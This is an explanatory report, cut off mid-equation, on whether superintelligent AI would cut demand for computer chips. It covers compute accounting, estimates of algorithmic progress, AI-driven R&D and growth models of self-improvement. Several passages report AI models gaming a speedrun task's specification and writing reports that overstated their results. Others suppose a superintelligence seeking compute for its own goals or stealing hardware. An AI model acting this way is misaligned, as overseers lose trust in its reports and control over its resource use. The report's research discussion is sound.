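# Whether Superintelligent AI Would Reduce the Demand for Computer Chips

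## What it means for AI to need less compute

AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents do their arithmetic on specialised chips, which the companies behind them buy by the million. Researchers keep finding ways to do the same work with less arithmetic, and AI systems have begun to help them. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would presumably be better at this than anyone. So one might expect it to redesign itself to run on fewer chips, and demand for chips to fall as a result.

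Up to now, efficiency and chip purchases have risen together. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard has shrunk about threefold a year, while spending on AI computing has grown more than a thousandfold over the deep learning era. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its author was answering commentators who expected chip demand to drop after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model cheaply.)

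Google also planned to spend more even as its models became cheaper to run. In *Q4 earnings call*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported that the company had cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025, and announced capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, later raised the range to $180 billion to $190 billion, about double the 2025 figure and six times that of 2022, most of it for technical infrastructure. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that answers from AI Mode, the conversational part of Google's search engine, had never been cheaper to produce, and that Google was still short of capacity.

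Part of the puzzle is verbal. "AI needs less compute" can mean several things, and some of them are true.

### The basic terms

Compute is computing work, or the capacity to do it. The work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second or in chips. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can in theory perform 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Newer chips are faster, so Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database counts them all in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

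Training builds a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 8,000 years at its rated peak speed.

Inference is running a finished model to do work. That work is usually measured in tokens, the units of text a model reads or writes, each often a short word or a piece of a longer one. AI companies mostly meter and price usage by the token. Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 400,000 tokens a month for every person alive.

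Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the computation per token by counting one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use. The Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time, so each token takes at least 64 billion operations. A request with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write takes nearly 600 trillion, which an H100 could in theory do in about a third of a second. A company has to do this computation, called inference, every time anybody uses the model, whereas it trains each model only once.

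Software efficiency is how much AI work of a given quality one unit of compute yields. At Epoch AI, Anson Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, measures its growth in training by how far the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls, whether because of better algorithms or better data. One of his examples is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of a larger one, BERT, on about 3% of the training compute. (The small model learned from the outputs of the large one, so somebody had to build the large one first.)

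Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a laboratory keeps the same chips for a year and its software becomes three times as efficient, its effective compute triples. It can then train a model that would have needed three times as many chips with the old software, or train last year's model again on a third of the chips. An increase in effective compute therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the laboratory will build a better model or use fewer chips.

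### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that AI will need less compute may mean that each task, each AI system, or all the world's AI combined will need less. Only the last of these claims implies that demand for chips will fall.

Software efficiency reduces the compute needed for each task. Google's 78% saving is largely of this kind, though some of it came from keeping chips busier. At 22% of the old unit cost, Google could handle about 4.5 times as much work without spending more. By Pichai's figures, the tokens that outside customers process through Google's programming interface rose from 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to 22 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of about 4.6-fold. Growth at that rate would roughly cancel out a yearly saving of 78%, and Google also has its own products to run and new models to train.

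A company can use less compute for each system while its total compute grows. In 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to a newsletter piece in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection, because it concentrated on post-training (the further training that follows a model's main run) with a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million over the same year. Roughly half of the 2025 compute went to research and training and half to inference, so using less to train one model made little difference to the total. "Per system" can also refer to one running copy. Each copy of a superintelligence might need only a modest machine, but together the copies could occupy every chip in the world if there were enough demand for them.

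AI's total compute use can grow even as each task needs less, much as its electricity use has grown while chips have become more efficient. Leading AI chips get about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but the total electricity they use keeps rising because companies install chips faster than engineers improve them.

Total compute use won't necessarily rise forever. Epoch AI grants that if AI stalled at roughly the level of chatbots, and nearly everyone who wanted a good one already had it, then a way to run the system on half the compute would mainly reduce total use.

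### Counting the chips

The connection between the claims fits on one line:

chips needed = AI work demanded ÷ (software efficiency × performance per chip)

This is an accounting identity, true by definition. Suppose the work is a number of tokens of a given quality per year. Software efficiency is then tokens per operation, and performance per chip is operations per chip per year. Multiplying the two gives tokens per chip per year, and dividing the work by that gives the number of chips needed. The identity also applies to training if the work is a training run to a given level of ability.

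If demand for AI work grows 10-fold in a year, while software efficiency grows 3-fold and performance per chip 1.4-fold, each chip does 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times as much work. The world then needs 10 ÷ 4.2, or about 2.4, times as many chips, even though each task takes a third of the compute it used to. Three such years would multiply the number of chips needed by more than 13. With the same efficiency gains, the number would fall only if demand grew less than 4.2-fold in a year.

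These numbers are rounded but plausible. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which would lower the answer from 2.4 to 2.1. The software figure matters much more. Ho's best guess for training is about 10-fold a year, with a wide margin either way, and replacing 3 with 10 in the original calculation gives 0.7. The world would then need nearly 30% fewer chips, even with AI work still growing 10-fold. So neither fast growth in demand nor fast growth in efficiency is enough to settle the question.

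Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed worldwide has been growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity of the hardware (chips times performance) has been growing 3.4-fold. The number of tokens per operation must therefore have roughly tripled each year, unless companies put idle chips to work or moved chips over from training. Epoch AI suspects that smaller and more efficient models made much of the growth possible. But nobody outside the companies knows the mix of models behind those tokens, so the threefold figure is only a guess at how much software efficiency improved.

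Performance per chip is also hard to measure. A chip that generates tokens one at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so operations per second can be a poor guide to useful work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* listing includes a November 2026 finding that capacity for agentic inference (the long, many-step jobs that AI agents do) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. "More chips" can mean more units, more computing power or more spending. Nvidia's H100 cost about six times as much as its 2016 P100 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A buyer who replaced five P100s with one H100 would own fewer chips, but would have spent more and have about twenty times the computing power.

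The identity alone isn't enough for a forecast, because a change in one term can change the others. When AI work gets cheaper, people ask for more of it, sometimes so much more that total compute use rises. This is called the Jevons paradox, and Fortune (2026) reports that one economist already sees it in AI spending. Some software improvements also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so a company has to buy more compute to get the larger saving. In a comparison that Ho cites, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in a small run and 26 times less in a run thirty times the size.

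### Chips in use and chips on order

The identity gives the stock of chips that must be in service at a given time, but chipmakers depend on the flow of orders each year. Orders equal the growth in the stock plus replacements for chips that go out of service, so the stock and the orders can move in opposite directions. For example, if the need for chips grows 2.4-fold from a stock of 100, buyers order 140 more, ignoring replacements. If the need grows by another 20% the next year, they order 48, so chip sales fall by about two-thirds even though AI uses more chips than ever. If the need shrank by even 1%, buyers would order only replacements.

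By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 16 million of these were running, if a chip takes a quarter of a year to go into service, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. With growth that fast, chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of the stock, and retirements hardly matter yet. Retirements would matter a great deal if the stock stopped growing, because chipmakers would then sell only replacements.

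Software improvements can also spread faster than chip improvements. A company can often load better software onto chips it already owns, whereas a better chip raises average performance only as buyers install it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives about three months for training a new leading model and years for building a new chip factory. A sudden jump in software efficiency would therefore come while the number of chips was nearly fixed. At first, it would leave chips idle, greatly increase the amount of AI work done, or do some of both.

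At present, chip purchases also understate demand. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026. While demand exceeds supply, a modest gain in efficiency could ease the shortage without reducing purchases.

### Whose demand

So far, the demand for AI work has come from people. Firms and consumers pay for answers, and AI companies pay for research and training because they expect to sell the results. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. When an AI agent starts more copies of a model to help with a job, the compute still serves the user's purpose, and the user pays for it.

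A superintelligence might also seek compute for its own goals, to think for longer, run more copies of itself or improve itself, even if no customer had asked it to. Its demand would depend on how much extra compute helped it achieve those goals, whereas people's demand depends on the price of AI work. A superintelligence could therefore need few chips to do its work but still want many, and it could also lead people to buy more.

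The next section covers software efficiency and how fast people and AI systems have raised it. The one after it covers the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, and whether that loop would make software efficiency grow faster. Later sections cover the ceiling on software efficiency, which determines how little compute a superintelligence could run on, and what an AI agent would do with the compute it saves, which affects the agent's own share of the work demanded. The report then covers how buyers respond to cheaper AI, which links the bottom of the fraction to the top, and how much AI work people could want, which limits their share of the top. The section on the expansion of chip production covers performance per chip and the number of chips that factories could supply. The last section before the conclusion puts all the growth rates into the identity to find which is fastest.

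## How fast people and AI systems have cut the compute a task needs

In the previous section's worked example, the world needed 2.4 times as many chips if software efficiency grew 3-fold in a year, and nearly 30% fewer if it grew 10-fold. Chip demand therefore depends heavily on this growth rate, and researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. Most of the gains they have measured came from human researchers, so those gains provide a baseline for judging what AI has added.

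### Where the threefold figure comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well a model predicts the next word in standard texts. The score on such a test is called the model's loss, and lower is better.

Newer models usually had more weights and more training text as well as better software, so a simple comparison of old with new would have mixed up software and compute. To separate them, Ho and colleagues started from a formula that other researchers had fitted to many training runs:

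loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied each model's N and D by factors that grow exponentially with its publication date, as though later models had more weights and training tokens than they really did, and looked for the growth rates that best fitted the scores. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if better software made each weight twice as effective every 24 months and each token twice as effective every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

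"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

Over about nine years this trend implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, while the compute used for training grew about a million-fold. But Ho and colleagues didn't observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, so the total is an extrapolation. They also assume, falsely, that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, conceded that this objection might be devastating.

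The threefold figure also comes from data that stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text. Laboratories have since put much more work into post-training, especially into teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. However, a model that reasons for longer uses more compute on every question, so the extra compute for inference offsets part of the saving in training.

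### Catching up and moving ahead

Later data give much higher rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of a range of ability levels on an index of AI tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them. The slope of the line is the rate at which the compute requirement fell. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most was about 60-fold. At the higher rate, the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months.

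Each line rests on only a few models, so the slopes can be extreme. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and which performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending a fivefold monthly saving over a year gives 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. MIRI's author also allows for a lot of noise, and expects a saving of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

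Even if the slopes are right, they measure savings in the compute a laboratory needs to match what another laboratory has already done. The follower can copy published methods and train its model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Researchers usually don't count the compute that went into the stronger model. These methods help the leader much less. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation might let a follower get the same ability from 10²⁴ FLOP, but it wouldn't let the leader get a better model out of another 10²⁵.

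Software efficiency at the frontier therefore probably grows more slowly than the catch-up rate. Both rates affect the demand for chips, but at different times. The compute needed to build the first superintelligence would fall at the frontier rate. After that, the compute needed to build another equally capable one could fall at the catch-up rate, perhaps 10-fold or more in a year.

Ho also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge, and the size of the gap suggests software gains of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, which the previous section used, covers post-training as well as pre-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

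### Savings that grow with scale

Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year implies that the software behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as the software behind OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found this odd because the two designs are fairly similar.

One possible explanation is that a few old improvements save more and more compute as training runs get bigger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), most of them at MIT's FutureTech group, tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components cut compute by less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the design language models commonly used before. All the changes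 together cut compute 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold. Multiplying the gains that individual papers report therefore probably overstates the total.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of increasing size, from about 1.6 million weights to 29 million. Compared with a Transformer without the main post-2017 improvements, the modern one saved about the same proportion of compute at each size. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with size, which is the widening gap mentioned in the previous section.

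To estimate what this meant for real models, they extended the trends to about 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable training runs in 2023. The total saving relative to the LSTM was 3,360-fold. The switch to the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from the Chinchilla correction of 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that laboratories had been making their models too large for the amount of training text. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together accounted for 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the whole decade's saving was under 100-fold.

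The 3,360-fold total corresponds to 2.1-fold a year, not far below the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but it has a different meaning because the measured growth depends on the design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that keeps a single modern design and only trains it with more compute each year. Its software efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

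If this is right, we can't assume that savings would continue at their historical rate if the world stopped buying chips. Part of the measured growth in software efficiency came from growth in compute, and that part would stop when compute stopped growing. A superintelligence on a fixed stock of chips would have to find savings that work at its existing scale.

The evidence isn't strong, though. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the LSTM trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. LSTMs might also have done better at large sizes if people had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned Transformers. The experiments also left out post-training and improvements in data.

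Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). They identified techniques that recurred in successive versions of well-known model families, then tried several of them on a cut-down GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three techniques that they had classed as useful at any scale together cut the compute needed by about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no benefit in training at that size. For the Transformer, they used other studies' estimates of a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson estimates that techniques that need a lot of compute to be useful may account for about 99% of the cumulative gain.

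The XLab experiments support only part of that claim. They show that some techniques help a small model and others don't, but the team couldn't measure the bigger gains because it had no large model. The 3.5-fold figure may also include savings in time, not just arithmetic, since one of the three techniques, FlashAttention, makes a model run faster without reducing the number of operations.

Tom Davidson, who researches how AI might accelerate its own development, objects that laboratories can find huge improvements by extrapolating from smaller experiments. He adds that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have been a lot of compute a few years ago.

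Savings that depend on scale can still reduce the number of chips a particular system needs. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. According to Josephson, DeepSeek gained most from techniques that work best at scale. XLab's *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that restrictions on chip exports may slow AI progress but can't fully prevent it.

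### How much of the progress is an artefact

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further, arguing that the usual figures are far too high. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks the eight-month halving time estimated by Ho and colleagues mostly reflects the effect of scale that the MIT group describes.

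Byrnes also doubts an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that software improvements were worth about 4-fold a year. Seven years at that rate would come to 16,000-fold. Byrnes suspects that the estimate counts some progress twice. For example, a laboratory might use its chips at 60% of their rated speed, then buy more and drop to 40% because the larger cluster spends more time moving data. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may well call that a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but the laboratory has only recovered the full benefit of the chips it bought. Such gains are also limited, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.

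As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits the 600-fold difference into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the program to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. By that split, the factors other than hardware multiply to a 100-fold reduction in cost over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

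The split is guesswork, and Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model. One reader pointed to more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the MIT group hadn't tested, and estimated that one of them, a training method called Muon, gives about a 2-fold efficiency gain by itself. Hans Gundlach answered that these fell outside the period his team had studied, which ended in mid-2023. Another reader noted that Ho and colleagues had data on models of different sizes and dates, so their method should in principle separate software progress from the effect of scale. But newer models in the data are so consistently larger that the results are very noisy.

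Byrnes accepts one of the high figures, an estimate that the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about 3-fold a year. It comes from a separate study by Gundlach and others, who looked only at openly available models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes attributes most of this fall to distillation. A reader objected that distillation gives a one-time gain in efficiency, not a continuing trend. Byrnes replied that a small model of fixed size keeps improving as the large model it is distilled from improves. If he is right, inference keeps needing less compute partly because developers keep training larger and better models, which also takes chips.

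### Better data

Ho thinks better data may explain more of the recent progress than better algorithms do, citing an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge. Early language models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Laboratories now heavily select and rewrite their text, generate more of it with AI, and spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for models to practise on. Ho adds that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than savings that depend on scale.

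In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much newer training text and newer recipes for building models each cut the compute needed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models with combinations of the two. They compared how much compute the models needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

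Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. The MIT group found much the same with components of the Transformer.

Improvements in data are in one way more promising for saving chips, because in these experiments they helped with a fixed and very small amount of compute. A laboratory wouldn't necessarily need more compute to benefit. But Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the collections they used are also selections from the same web archive, and filtering can only improve a fixed archive so much. They didn't test whether text written by AI can replace text from the archive.

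They also caution against treating the 3.7-fold gain as the whole value of better models. Much of the research on models has gone into keeping very large training runs stable, which allows laboratories to use more compute and doesn't show up as a saving. That work probably increases demand for chips.

The estimates so far measure different things, and it would be a mistake to average them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed result |
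|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at the scale of 2023, from 2012 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla | 1.3-fold or less |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |
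| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, recent years | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The low figures mostly leave out post-training, where much of the recent progress has been, and the highest ones include help that a leading developer can't get. For training at the frontier, an estimate of 2-fold to 10-fold a year seems reasonable. For running finished models, which takes about half of OpenAI's compute, the 3-fold estimate is more relevant than any figure in the table.

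### What AI systems have saved

The clearest measurements of AI's own contribution come from Google. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One of its tasks was to improve the rule that assigns jobs to servers in Google's data centres. A server can run out of memory while its processors stand idle, or the other way round, and AlphaEvolve's rule wastes less of both. According to Google DeepMind, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

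AlphaEvolve also sped up kernels, which are short programs that each tell an AI chip how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. It made an important kernel for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by only 1% because the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. It also made a kernel for FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster, but the saving across a whole model would again depend on how much of the time that kernel takes.

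These savings are small next to the human baseline, though 0.7% of a budget the size of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 would still be more than $1.2 billion. If the compute needed for a given result falls 2.8-fold a year, it falls by 1% every three or four days. To match that historical rate, AI would have to find savings like these a hundred times a year, and they would all have to add up.

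By 2026 AI systems were doing far more of the work, though it's harder to say how much compute this saved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol post-trained Luna from a rather vague instruction. OpenAI's researchers also use Sol to debug and optimise the systems they train models on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it claimed that Luna and another smaller model, Terra, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test for AI agents at about a sixteenth of the estimated cost, as Latent Space reported. This comparison between two companies' products doesn't show how much compute OpenAI saved relative to its own earlier models, or how much of any saving came from AI.

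OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving. Inference code largely determines how many chips a company needs to answer its users, so agents were weak at one of the jobs that matter most for chip demand.

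Coding agents have so far added to the compute that research uses, whatever they save by making models more efficient. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used them consumed more than $600 worth of tokens a day at list prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October the median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. List prices include a profit margin, so the chips behind these tokens cost OpenAI less. The number of experiments per active researcher was also at a record high in August.

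AI systems might still get more out of each experiment. In a test called TasteVal, researchers gave 20 models eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data, and asked them to propose experiments. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model and returned the results. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of 24 human specialists with 2.3 times less compute for experiments. That would save 57% of a compute budget used entirely for such problems.

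The leading models' efficiency on this measure had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results doubled only about every 15 months. TasteVal also used problems that give quick, easily checked answers, and the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth working on.

### Whether AI is ahead of people yet

AI is at least as good as skilled people at problems with a clear score. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Many efficiency problems also have a clear score, since anyone can time a kernel or check whether a model reaches the same loss with less compute.

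AI systems may also cheat when they are given a clear score to improve. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an experiment in which three models were asked to shorten the time it takes to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in both speed and specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. So at least some of the savings that AI systems report will need checking.

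AI did much worse when it had to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test in which two models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to find a method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether AI can invent one.

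Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere found similar weaknesses, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the original authors to review the papers the agents produced. The reviewers rejected both. Some of the agents' proposed directions impressed them, but the agents dropped these after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents also abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The sample was very small, at two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them.

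If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the improvement in pre-training came from one new design and one correction, and both proved far more valuable in large experiments than in small ones. AI is currently best at work with quick, clear feedback, where people have found many small savings. Better data may be an exception. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that many past improvements in training text are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and comparing the models.

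Evidence also suggests that AI is already speeding up a leading laboratory as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI and found that the acceleration didn't come from the company's additional compute.

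If so, most of the speedup presumably came from software. Doubling the speed of progress would square the yearly factor, so a laboratory whose software efficiency had been growing 3-fold a year would now see 9-fold growth. This is only an illustration, because METR measured scores on tests of ability, not the compute needed for a fixed task. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence for the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

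Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test scores exaggerate how useful AI is in practice, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower gains on real work. Google DeepMind's October 2026 account of its own progress fits his view. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the lab had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

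In an interview published at the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the change came very recently or AI helped only enough to keep progress at its usual rate as the work got harder. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements rather than one executive's judgement. But it covers a single laboratory, and METR's best estimate for Anthropic is that AI was already responsible for most of a near doubling in speed.

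## When AI that improves AI software would speed up

Progress in AI software would keep accelerating on the same chips only if each improvement added enough research capacity to bring the next one sooner, even as improvements became harder to find. If this condition isn't met, AI can double a laboratory's pace of research without causing any further acceleration. If progress did keep accelerating, the compute needed for a task could fall much faster than in the past, even if no one bought more chips.

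In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity would be "the last invention that man need ever make", because it would also be better at designing machines. It would design a better machine, that machine would do the same, and Good had no doubt that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), at MIRI, treated whether self-improving AI would speed up as an open question about returns on investment. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to k new neutrons. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. At a k of 1.0006, the neutrons in the Chicago reactor doubled every two minutes. For a self-improving AI, the similar number would be how much further improvement each improvement makes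 possible, which Yudkowsky didn't try to calculate.

His scenarios have very different consequences for chipmakers. If k is well below 1, faster chips accomplish so little more than slower ones that Intel has no reason to build new factories. If k is well above 1, an AI improves itself by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing access to vastly more hardware.

### The loop on a fixed stock of chips

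Researchers have since made the question more precise with a model from the economics of growth. Let A be software efficiency, and let R be all the research anyone has done on it so far. In units where both start at 1, the model is

A = R^r

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Doubling the research multiplies efficiency by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, if r is 0.8, and by about 2.3 if r is 1.2.

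Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so

research done per year = c × A

where c depends on the number of chips.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how long each doubling of A takes. To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

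2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so the doubling time stays the same. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows but never stops.

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take roughly three years at r = 1.2, five years at r = 1 and twelve years at r = 0.8. Above r = 1, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, about four and a half years at r = 1.2. No real system could double infinitely many times, so the model must fail before then.

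Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a slightly more general version, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

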